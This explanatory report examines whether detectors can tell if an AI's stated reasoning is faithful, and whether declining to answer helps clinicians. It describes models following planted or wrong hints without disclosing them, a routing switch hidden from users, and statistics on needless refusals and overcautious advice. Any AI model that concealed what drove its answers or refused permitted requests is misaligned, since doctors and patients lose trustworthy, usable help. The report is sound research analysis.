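4. It measures the distance between the two maps and calls the reasoning unfaithful if the distance is too large.

The table gives F1 scores on Llama's reasoning in FaithCoT-Bench.

| Test | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biology |
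|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| Inserting mistakes | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Removing steps | 27.6 | 50.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
| Best judge model | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| Circuit-based detector | 60.8 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 79.7 |

Shen and colleagues describe their circuit-based detector as the best available, but their comparison leaves out the judge in the table, which came from the earlier benchmark paper. That judge did far better on logic, while the detector led by 0.5 to 5 points in the other subjects. Each subject had about 100 questions or fewer, so leads of that size are weak evidence that the detector is better.

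The detector also takes a lot of computing power. The researchers ran it on a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and tested it only on Llama 3.1 8B. It trains on labelled examples, so it learns partly from the same doubtful judgements. When they trained it on one subject and tested it on another, it often did well, but its F1 score fell by more than half in most of the combinations involving algebra.

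### Whether detectors give stable verdicts

A clinic would use a detector on patients' cases, and perhaps on models, that the detector's developers never saw. Mohammad and colleagues tested six detectors on 14,996 chains of thought derived from 750 questions. The set included chains changed in ways that should not affect their faithfulness, such as paraphrasing and translation between English and Turkish.

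Each of the five existing detectors lost at least 0.15 AUROC in new settings. One that relied on editing the reasoning fell from 0.85 to 0.57 in the other language, and one based on the model's attention patterns fell from 0.77 to 0.48, no better than guessing. Changes that should have made no difference reversed these detectors' verdicts 25% to 31% of the time.

Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of the instability to random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a detector's training. Two copies trained on the same data with different seeds can disagree about the same explanation. But their breakdown supports that figure only for the attention-based detector, at 82%. For the other five, seeds account for 27% to 30% of the instability. Averaging several copies therefore helps only a little. For one detector, averaging four copies lowered the rate of reversed verdicts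 from 27% to 23%.

Their own detector, SIFT, tracks how hidden states change as the model reasons. It changed its verdict in only 10% of these comparisons. It is certified to be wrong in at most a quarter of the verdicts it gives, but it achieves this by withholding a verdict on 51% of cases, and the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones used to certify it. SIFT also tends to withhold a verdict when the model is more likely to be wrong, which is when a doctor might most want one. The model's answer was right in 48% of the cases without a verdict and 67% of those with one.

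The paper's exact figures may be unreliable. It defines a detector's overall score so that it can't exceed the share of cases the detector judges, yet it reports that SIFT judges 49% of cases and scores 0.72. It also reports SIFT results for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, although SIFT needs a model's hidden states and the developers of those models don't release them. The finding that detectors do worse in new settings is easier to believe, since the probes and the circuit-based detector also did worse in new settings.

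### How often a detector should withhold its verdict

Someone has to review the cases on which a detector gives no verdict. Mohammad and colleagues calculate the average cost of a case as follows, where coverage is the share of cases the detector judges and the base rate is the share of reasons that are unfaithful:

cost = coverage × [base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm] + (1 − coverage) × cost of review

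Suppose 40% of reasons are unfaithful, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 10 and a review as 2. If the detector judges every case, misses 30% of unfaithful reasons and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones, the average loss is 1.32. If it judges only the clearest 62% of cases, sends the rest for review and both error rates halve, the average loss is 1.17, which is only slightly better.

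The researchers also assume a base rate of 40% and estimate the best share to send for review in four settings. The costs below are multiples of the cost of a false alarm.

| Setting | Cost of a miss | Cost of a review | Share to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational assessment | 3 | 1 | 22% |
| Scientific verification | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| Content moderation | 10 | 2 | 38% |
| Real-time monitoring | 20 | 0.5 | 46% |

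The last row is doubtful. The analysis uses an error rate of about 15% for SIFT when it judges half the cases. If that rate applied equally to faithful and unfaithful reasons, each case SIFT judged would cost about 1.3, while a review costs 0.5, so having a person review everything would cost less than using the detector. The 46% makes sense only if SIFT misses no more than about 6% of unfaithful reasons. The base rate matters too, since the experts labelled only about 26% of the examples in the current release of FaithCoT-Bench as unfaithful. A clinic can use the formula but should put in its own error rates and costs.

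### Whether a model can judge its own reason

Asking the assistant whether the reason it gave was the real one would take much less work. But the reply is just another stated reason, unless the model has information about its own processing that an outsider lacks. Researchers call this privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares self-explaining models to MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s with a built-in explanation system. MYCIN followed written rules and could list the ones it had applied, but a language model has no such list to consult.

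*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations is also evidence for privileged access. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that models guessed their own temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) no better than another model's.

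Researchers can also plant a concept directly in a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can sometimes report such states accurately but may also make up claims about themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards the concept. The four models they tested often reported that someone had tampered with their internal activity when nobody had. The models seem to have noticed that something was unusual, but not what caused it.

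Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the models might not have used their internal states. Singh and colleagues want further evidence that a model represents its own states before calling its reports introspection. The doctor doesn't need that evidence, because a report that age tipped the answer is useful to her if it is reliably true, whatever produces it.

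Training may make such reports more reliable. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), it takes significantly less data to train a model to explain itself than to train another model to explain it. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features in a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. That is close to what the doctor wants to know about age. But the models may have been recalling a general habit rather than observing a particular decision. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also describes training models to report on their internal states, but leaves open whether models have privileged access to those states without this training.

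OpenAI has experimented with confessions, in which a model follows its answer with a separate report on whether it complied with its instructions, and earns its reward for that report only by being honest. A confession could expose a shortcut that the model can recognise. It offers less protection against an influence the model can't detect, and the man's age may be such an influence.

A self-report can still save work. The clinic could ask the assistant which changes to the record would reverse its answer, then test those changes. If the assistant names age, the clinic can find the influence in a few dozen runs instead of 260. If it doesn't, the clinic should test age anyway.

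### What a clinic can obtain today

A clinic that uses a commercial assistant over the internet can change facts and ask again, and can have another model judge the explanation. It usually can't edit the chain of thought, and may see only a summary of it. Its best option is to change a few facts whose influence the doctor would want to know about. It might find that lowering the man's age cut the share of yes answers from 90% to 20%, though the explanation never mentioned age. The doctor can use that finding directly, whereas a verdict of "unfaithful" would leave her wondering what was wrong. The judge model is a reasonable extra check for contradictions and gaps, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

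A hospital that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can also use probes or circuit tracing. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading models. The hospital would have to train the detector on its own model's explanations, test it on patients like its own, and repeat the test whenever it updated the model. It should label the explanations by changing facts in the records, not by asking experts which ones sound faithful. It could then run the slow test on a sample of cases and use a probe to choose others to check more closely. That would save computing time, but a probe trained on cases involving age and sex might miss an explanation that left out something else.

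## Finding out whether an unfaithful reason means a worse answer

Declining when a reason is unfaithful lowers the misdiagnosis rate only if the answers that come with such reasons are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 cases, gets 200 wrong, and gives an unfaithful reason in 300. If 120 of those 300 answers are wrong, declining all 300 leaves 80 errors in 700 answers, and the error rate falls from 20% to 11%. If 60 are wrong, the clinic gives up 300 answers and the error rate stays at 20%. If only 30 are wrong, the error rate rises to 24%. Researchers have found some support for each of these patterns, depending on how they measured faithfulness.

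### Right hints and wrong hints

The evidence that a filter could backfire comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reran the hint test in July 2026. A person designed the experiments and an automated research system carried them out. They covered thirty models: ten Claude models, ten of OpenAI's GPT models, four of Google's Gemini models and six with downloadable weights. The questions came from MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Redwood asked each question with six types of hint:

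- a remark by the user about what the answer might be
- an invented earlier turn in which the model had already given the answer
- a black square beside the right option in ten worked examples, and beside the hinted option in the real question
- a block of data about the question that included an answer key
- a piece of grading code that revealed the answer
- a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer

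Every model still followed wrong hints some of the time. The newer Claude models followed them less often than older ones, but much more often than Anthropic's system cards had suggested, so the hint test is less obsolete than it seemed.

Redwood counted only hints that pointed to an option the model hadn't chosen without the hint. When a model switched to that option, a judge model decided whether the reasoning behind the switch both mentioned the hint and relied on it. All thirty models were more often faithful when the hint they followed was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points.

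Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model that gets a right hint may also work out a sound solution, and the judge then can't tell whether it relied on the hint. When Redwood counted any mention of the hint as faithful, the median gap fell to 21 points. Also, a right hint can only change an answer that was wrong the first time, and models sometimes correct those answers without a hint when asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Redwood therefore asked those questions five times without a hint and dropped the ones a model ever got right, about 41% of them, which left a median gap of 19 points. Applying both corrections together might shrink the gap further, but with either correction alone it remained in all thirty models.

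A likely explanation is that the model can present a valid argument for a right answer without mentioning the hint, while the hint may be the best argument available for a wrong one.

Filtering answers by faithfulness would reduce accuracy in these cases. Suppose a model follows 100 right hints and 100 wrong ones, and discloses 40 of the right hints and 74 of the wrong ones. If the clinic discards every answer whose explanation omits the hint, it keeps 40 right answers and 74 wrong ones, and accuracy falls from 50% to 35%. If the disclosure rates differed by 19 points instead of 34, accuracy would fall to 40%. Something similar could happen when the hint is a doctor's suspicion. If her suspicions are usually right, most of the answers the filter discards will be right too.

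Redwood's results for right hints come from few questions. Most models had between 14 and 63 usable questions from MMLU and between 11 and 83 from GPQA, and each question appeared with all six hints, so the measurements aren't independent. Right hints were used only on questions the model had failed, whereas nearly every question could take a wrong hint, so the comparison mixes the effect of the hint with the difficulty of the question. Many of the newer models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentioned. The results also depend on the judge, since Claude 3 Opus rated the same transcripts as significantly less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Redwood also could not reproduce the original hint test's figures for DeepSeek R1.

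*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more general objection to hint tests. Any readable account of a model's reasoning has to leave things out, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. This applies most when the hint is correct, because the hint and the model's own work may both have contributed to the answer. But the distinction doesn't matter for a filter, which discards the answer either way.

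### When experts label the reasoning

FaithCoT-Bench, the collection of reasoning that two experts labelled, gives the opposite result. Angdembay and colleagues counted 340 unfaithful chains of thought among 1,303 in the released data, and 233 of the 340 ended in a wrong answer, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful ones. Using a perfect detector of what the experts called unfaithful to discard answers would therefore cut the error rate from 39% to 29%, but it would also discard 107 right answers. Shen and colleagues published somewhat different counts with the benchmark. Those counts imply a similar improvement, from 33% to 24%, but nearly half of the discarded answers (185 of 389) would be right.

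There are reasons to discount this. Angdembay and colleagues think the experts could probably see whether an answer was right, which may have affected how they judged the reasoning behind it. The experts also counted broken logic as a form of unfaithfulness, and Shen and colleagues classed 58% of the unfaithful cases that way. Broken logic very likely leads to more wrong answers, so a filter based on these labels may improve accuracy mainly by catching bad reasoning, whether or not the model reported that reasoning truthfully.

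The difficulty of the questions could also explain the link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. On the logic questions, the experts found unfaithful reasoning in 18% of the easy cases and 38% of the hard ones, and models make more mistakes on hard questions anyway. The link also doesn't hold reliably when comparing whole models instead of single answers. On algebra, Qwen 2.5 was more accurate than Llama 3.1 (89% against 75%), but more of its reasoning was unfaithful (26% against 22%).

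*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures faithfulness without human judgements. It uses a language model to map which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measures how much the tested model's predictions also depend on other steps. The more an answer depends on steps that don't support it, the more unfaithful it is considered. By this measure, unfaithful answers were not consistently more likely to be wrong. For the largest model, wrong answers were slightly more faithful than right ones on two sets of maths problems, but somewhat less faithful on questions that require combining several facts.

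Liu and colleagues did consistently find that answers tended to be more unfaithful when the model was more uncertain, meaning that its probabilities were spread over many possible words as it wrote the answer. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.80. So this kind of unfaithfulness may be a sign of uncertainty, although a model's confidence is generally a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. If the clinic wants to detect uncertainty, it could measure it directly and skip the map of logical steps.

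### Counting only right or only wrong answers

Some researchers calculate faithfulness only on questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how this biases the result. They gave models short chains of integer arithmetic in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Each model solved the original problem and then, in a separate request, a version with one intermediate value replaced by a new number. They counted the response as faithful if the model's second answer followed from the new number.

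GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, produced these results on 1,000 problems:

| Answers counted | Problems | Faithful responses | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 507 | 50.7% |
| Right answers only | 515 | 299 | 58.1% |
| Wrong answers only | 485 | 208 | 42.9% |

The model is the same in every row, but its score changes by up to 15 points with the choice of answers. Pan and Pan give an exact formula for the bias from counting only right answers:

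bias = (share both right and faithful − share right × share faithful) ÷ share right

For GLM-5.3, the bias from counting only right answers is (0.299 − 0.515 × 0.507) ÷ 0.515, or about 7.4 percentage points. If being right and being faithful were unrelated, the bracketed terms would cancel, leaving no bias. Counting only wrong answers reverses the sign and divides by the share of wrong answers, which gives −7.8 points. The formula is algebra, so it holds for any measure of faithfulness. On Redwood's questions, where right answers came with less faithful reasons, counting only right answers would make a model look less faithful than it is.

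A hospital can easily make this mistake by examining the assistant's explanations only after a misdiagnosis, which limits it to the bottom row of the table. A hospital that compares two products using published scores should also check which answers each developer counted. Pan and Pan construct a theoretical case in which one model is faithful 45% of the time and another 70%. When only right answers are counted, the first scores 50% and the second 31%, so the less faithful model appears more faithful. That reversal requires models that often reach right answers by shortcuts, and the main experiments did not detect this behavior.

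Three other models also scored 1.6 to 6.0 points higher on right answers, but two of those differences could be due to chance. Difficulty again explains part of the pattern. On problems with one editable operation, GLM-5.3 got 75% right and responded faithfully to 92% of the edits. On problems with eight, those figures were 36% and 42%. The number of operations accounts for 43% of the bias, and the cause of the rest has not been established.

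By the same counts, if GLM-5.3 answered only the 507 problems on which it responded faithfully, its accuracy would rise from 51.5% to 59.0%, but it would withhold 216 of its 515 right answers. This modest gain is weak evidence for filtering on reasons, because the model had to do the edited sum correctly to count as faithful. A model that reported its steps honestly but added badly would be counted as unfaithful. The test also never compared the model's written explanation with anything.

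### Accuracy after filtering

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure accuracy after filtering on faithfulness, and the closest ones test a modified version of the policy. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had models write several chains of thought for each question, then picked the one with the best score. On 500 maths problems, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 79% with ordinary reasoning to 87%, compared with 83% for a method that combines several sampled answers. On easier school maths problems, the full version of their method scored 91.8%, slightly below the 92.4% for ordinary reasoning.

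Sun and colleagues call a chain faithful if its steps are correct and follow from each other, which is closer to soundness. They also multiply the faithfulness score by the model's own estimate of how likely the chain is to lead to the right answer, so we can't credit the improvement to faithfulness alone. Because the method always gives an answer, the results show that choosing better reasoning can improve accuracy, but not what happens to the error rate when an assistant declines.

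*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a way to predict errors without judging faithfulness. The researchers cut a chain of thought partway through, had the model rewrite the rest and checked whether it reached the same answer. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. Across five models and four sets of maths and science questions, reappearance was the best predictor of correctness in most settings. Giving reappearing answers more weight in a vote matched the best accuracy of ordinary majority voting with a median of 4.6 times less text. A clinic that only wants fewer wrong answers would do better to start with this kind of signal than with a faithfulness detector.

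Another way to look for a link is to train a model to reason more faithfully and see whether its accuracy changes. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to write more faithful and less roundabout reasoning. Compared with standard training, this reduced its unfaithfulness score on maths problems from 19.8% to 18.3% and barely changed its accuracy, which rose from 78.2% to 78.8%. The change in faithfulness was small, so a larger one might still affect accuracy.

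A clinic can test the filter on its own records if it has a few hundred past cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis. It can find the unfaithful explanations by changing facts such as age, then compare the error rate in those cases with the overall rate. It can make this comparison separately for easy and hard cases to see whether the filter does more than pick out the hard ones.

### Right answers that will fail elsewhere

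That comparison can miss a more dangerous kind of unfaithful reason, which hides a rule that works on the clinic's records but would fail once doctors acted on it. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

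Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that rated them as low-risk was therefore right about past patients, and would have been right about new patients at the same hospitals as long as doctors ignored the rating. If the hospitals had followed it and sent people with asthma home, those patients would have lost the care that made their risk low.

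The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method whose workings people can inspect. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they could not tell what other rules of this kind it had learned. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of readable model to pneumonia records and reached about the same accuracy as the best opaque ones. The newer model also learned the asthma rule, but doctors could see and remove it.

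A language model might learn the same rule and explain its "low risk" answer by pointing to the patient's normal blood pressure. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a model can answer clinical questions correctly while citing medical concepts that don't determine its response, and doctors may trust it too much as a result. Tests against past records would count the "low risk" answer as a success. Changing the patient's asthma status and asking again would expose the rule, but only if someone thought to try it.

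A faithfulness filter would block the answer that cited blood pressure, but not one that gave asthma as the reason for low risk, because that reason is faithful. The patient would depend on a doctor reading that reason and knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

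## Weighing the harm of declining against the harm of a false reason

When an assistant declines to say whether the man over 60 has heart disease, his doctor still has to decide, with less help and perhaps later. When it answers with a false reason, she may accept a wrong answer she would otherwise have questioned. Researchers have measured both harms, though seldom in the same experiment. Withholding wrong advice prevents only part of the harm the advice would do, because people decide differently once they know an AI has declined. The evidence that explanations lead clinicians to accept wrong answers is mixed, and the findings vary with the kind of explanation.

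### How people decide when an AI withholds its answer

Researchers usually evaluate selective prediction without having anyone work with the system. They collect people's answers and the AI's answers to the same cases separately, then calculate how well the two would have done together if the AI had answered some cases and people the rest. The calculation assumes that a doctor who learns that the AI has declined will decide just as she would without an AI.

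Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from the Serengeti, taken by automatic cameras whenever something seemed to move. They asked 198 online participants whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs that an AI had found too uncertain to classify. For each photograph, they told participants that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither. The AI's predictions were right for exactly half of the photographs.

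Participants got 58.4% right with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder by suggesting that the photograph was difficult, but they didn't record how long people took. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction did 8.7 percentage points worse than people who saw no message. When it was right, they did only 5.1 points better, probably because most would have given the right answer anyway.

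These results support declining rather than showing a doubtful answer. But the participants were not experts and faced no consequences for mistakes. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, although Bondi and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold for every task.

The results for clinicians are less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, whose case descriptions were based on real records. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them or none. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. About half saw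 all of the AI's predictions. For the others, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the predictions it had got wrong.

The system chose what to hide by looking up the patients' true diagnoses. It therefore caught every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were right. No real system could do so well. The table covers the conditions for which the system would hide the prediction.

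| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the extra overtreatment. But clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when the AI misled them, and more often than when they worked without it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, for this condition, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. So a hospital that looked only at the share of correct decisions could think that declining had solved most of the problem.

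The clinicians may have taken a missing AI score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. Or the conditions that the AI did score may have come to mind more easily. The second explanation can't apply to an assistant that answers a single yes-or-no question, so the case of the man over 60 is in some ways closer to the Serengeti experiment. An assistant that lists possible diagnoses and leaves out the doubtful ones is closer to the clinicians' experiment.

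The cases without AI always came first, which weakens the comparison with working alone. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups, so some of the rise could come from tiredness or from having any AI in the task. The fall in correct decisions from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, although the rise in missed treatments probably isn't.

Experience with decision-support tools may also reduce the harm of declining. When the AI declined, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one, but by only 2 points among those who had. If experience caused the difference, training might prevent most of the harm. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

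### Lost advice, extra work and delay

Both experiments concern answers that an AI had good grounds to withhold. But a filter that withheld every answer with an unfaithful reason would also hide many correct ones, and users would lose the benefit of those. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with it. Some of the gain may come from practice, because they worked without the AI first. If the AI caused the rest, a filter that hid predictions more or less at random would lose that benefit on every scan whose prediction it hid.

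Declined cases also take people's time. In an appendix, Bondi and colleagues estimate that a system deferring on 1% of photographs would leave about 1,000 a month for people to review. That would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000. The 302 hours assumes ten seconds per photograph, but they estimate that an easy one takes only one second. If all but the deferred photographs were easy, reviewing the full set would take about 33 hours, and about a twelfth of that time would go to the deferred 1%. Declined cases tend to be the hard ones, so a clinic that planned its staffing by the share of cases declined would set aside too little time.

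If the cardiologist has too little time to review the cases the assistant declines, patients have to wait. Suppose the clinic sees 400 patients a month, the assistant declines 30% of the cases, and she needs 15 minutes for each. She would need 30 hours a month to review them all. If she has only 20, the backlog grows by 40 patients every month. The harm from waiting depends on the condition. A few hours' delay in giving antibiotics can be dangerous for someone with severe pneumonia, while a patient with mild, stable chest pain may be able to wait a week for a test.

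Some users have nobody else to ask when an assistant declines. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours. Someone who gets no answer at night may search the web, try another chatbot or do nothing. How much they lose depends on how good that alternative is. In a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people in Britain decided what to do in medical scenarios, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Those helped by a language model chose no better than those who used whatever they normally would, often a search engine. So these people might have lost little if the model had declined to answer. But the trial used models from 2024, and part of the trouble was that people left out important details when they described the symptoms. Current assistants may be better at asking for them.

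Sometimes the system itself passes a declined request to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, when Claude Fable 5's safety checks flagged a request in Anthropic's coding tool, the request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so someone who read only the answer wouldn't have known. Developers who used the model through its programming interface got no answer to a flagged request unless they had set up a fallback. Those flags had nothing to do with doubt about an answer, but a clinic that passed declined cases to a second model could easily make the same mistake of leaving the switch out of the answer. The doctor needs to know which model answered, because what she has learned about the first one's accuracy may not apply to the second.

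### Needless refusals and excessive caution

Developers publish how often their models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but these figures don't cover declining out of doubt. In September 2026, Anthropic reported the refusal rates below for harmless requests in 16 sensitive areas and seven languages. The first column covers models used through the programming interface without extra instructions, and the second covers Anthropic's consumer app, which adds its own instructions.

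| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The rates are also low on topics close to medicine. In the consumer app, these models refused at most 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, and at most 0.31% of those about eating disorders.

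The app's instructions made the models refuse slightly more harmless requests but also made the models safer. Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 94.7% of harmful requests without the instructions and 99.5% with them. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in a June 2026 system card. In cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

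Users may see more refusals than the models' own rates suggest, because developers also screen requests with separate programs called classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests, but that the company was still working to reduce false alarms from its cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also writes its own test requests, so a hospital's questions could produce a different rate. Still, the published figures suggest that a clinic using one of these models is unlikely to have many questions refused because they concern a sensitive subject.

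An assistant that answers can also be overcautious, for instance by telling everybody to see a doctor. The clearest evidence comes from online symptom checkers, an older kind of software that asks a series of questions and then suggests what to do. In 2015, Hannah Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of them on 45 standard cases. The programs gave appropriate advice in 80% of the emergencies but in only 33% of the cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home. In the rest of those mild cases, they recommended care the patient didn't need.

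Language models have become less cautious in at least one respect. Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that 26% of models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but only about 1% did in 2025. This drop doesn't show that models now send fewer people to a doctor needlessly. A hospital can measure needless referrals by giving the assistant cases that the hospital's doctors consider mild and counting how many it refers.

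### Why the burden can fall unevenly

Most selective prediction systems decline when the model's confidence falls below a set level. The rule is the same for everyone, but its effects can differ between groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this rule on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models declined more cases, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or became less accurate. In one collection, declining half of all cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. In a collection of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell.

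In one of their examples, a model had to detect fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray. Doctors often drain the fluid through a tube in the chest, and the tube shows up on the X-ray, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It will do well on patients who are already being treated, but it may confidently miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who need a diagnosis most. Having the model decline when its confidence is low doesn't help much, because it would still give the wrong answers it is confident about.

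In the invented example below, 1,000 patients all have fluid around the lung, and the clinic declines every answer below a certain confidence.

| | With a tube | Without a tube | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right answers with no declining | 810 (90%) | 50 (50%) | 860 (86%) |
| Cases declined | 200 (22%) | 40 (40%) | 240 (24%) |
| Right answers among the rest | 670 of 700 (96%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 695 of 760 (91%) |

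Patients without a tube are nearly twice as likely to get no answer, and those who do get one are misdiagnosed more often than before. A manager who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that declining had worked. The real X-ray results were less extreme, since the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the model declined more cases.

Jones and colleagues found that the problem shrank when they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, and that declining then improved accuracy for all groups. Such training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and a clinic that buys a finished assistant can't retrain it. The clinic can still fill in a table like this one from its own records.

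Small groups can also suffer because a model has seen too few people like them. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, compare a group of three people with a group of 100, none of whom has the condition in question. A standard way to estimate the risk for the next person, if we start with no idea of the true rate, is:

estimated risk = (people with the condition + 1) ÷ (people in the group + 2)

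This gives 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, for the small group and 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%, for the large one. If an assistant answered "no" only when the risk was below 10%, it would answer for the large group and decline for the small one, although nobody in either group had been ill.

Minorities are more likely to be in small groups. In US census records often used to test such methods, 37% of non-white people belong to groups of 25 or fewer with identical recorded details, compared with 9% of white people. O'Neill and Costello propose a method that uses evidence from broader groups when a group is small. It declines only when the evidence contradicts both possible answers, as when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have the condition. The method counts matching records in tables of categories, which a language model doesn't do, so a clinic can't assume that its assistant has the same problem or that the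 same remedy would work.

Declining when the assistant's reasons are unfaithful could create a different imbalance. If age changes the assistant's answers mainly for older patients and the assistant never mentions it, a filter that catches the omission will mostly decline older patients' cases. Those patients would avoid a hidden influence but wait longer.

### Whether explanations make people accept wrong answers

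In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an earlier trial in *JAMA* that closely resembles the heart-disease example. They asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was a chest X-ray with the areas that had influenced the AI marked in colour.

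Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The changes from that level, in percentage points, were:

| AI predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations did not make clinicians more likely to accept biased predictions. If anything, they helped slightly, but the difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

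The trial is more worrying for anyone who expects a true reason to protect doctors. The coloured areas for the biased models often had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning, yet the clinicians did almost as badly as those who saw no explanation. A policy of declining when the reason is false assumes that doctors would use a true one well. But coloured areas on an X-ray are hard to interpret, and a doctor could much more easily question a stated reason such as "I answered yes mainly because he is over 80".

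Other studies of medical images also found that explanations had little effect on accuracy. In the study of neurosurgeons, they raised accuracy only from 87.7% to 88.5%, which was not statistically significant. The review also describes an experiment with 118 people, in which explanations that showed how an image would have to differ to change the AI's answer won more trust than two other kinds. The participants weren't medical experts, and more trust is an improvement only when the advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but it used only cases in which the advice was correct, so it could not have detected a harmful effect.

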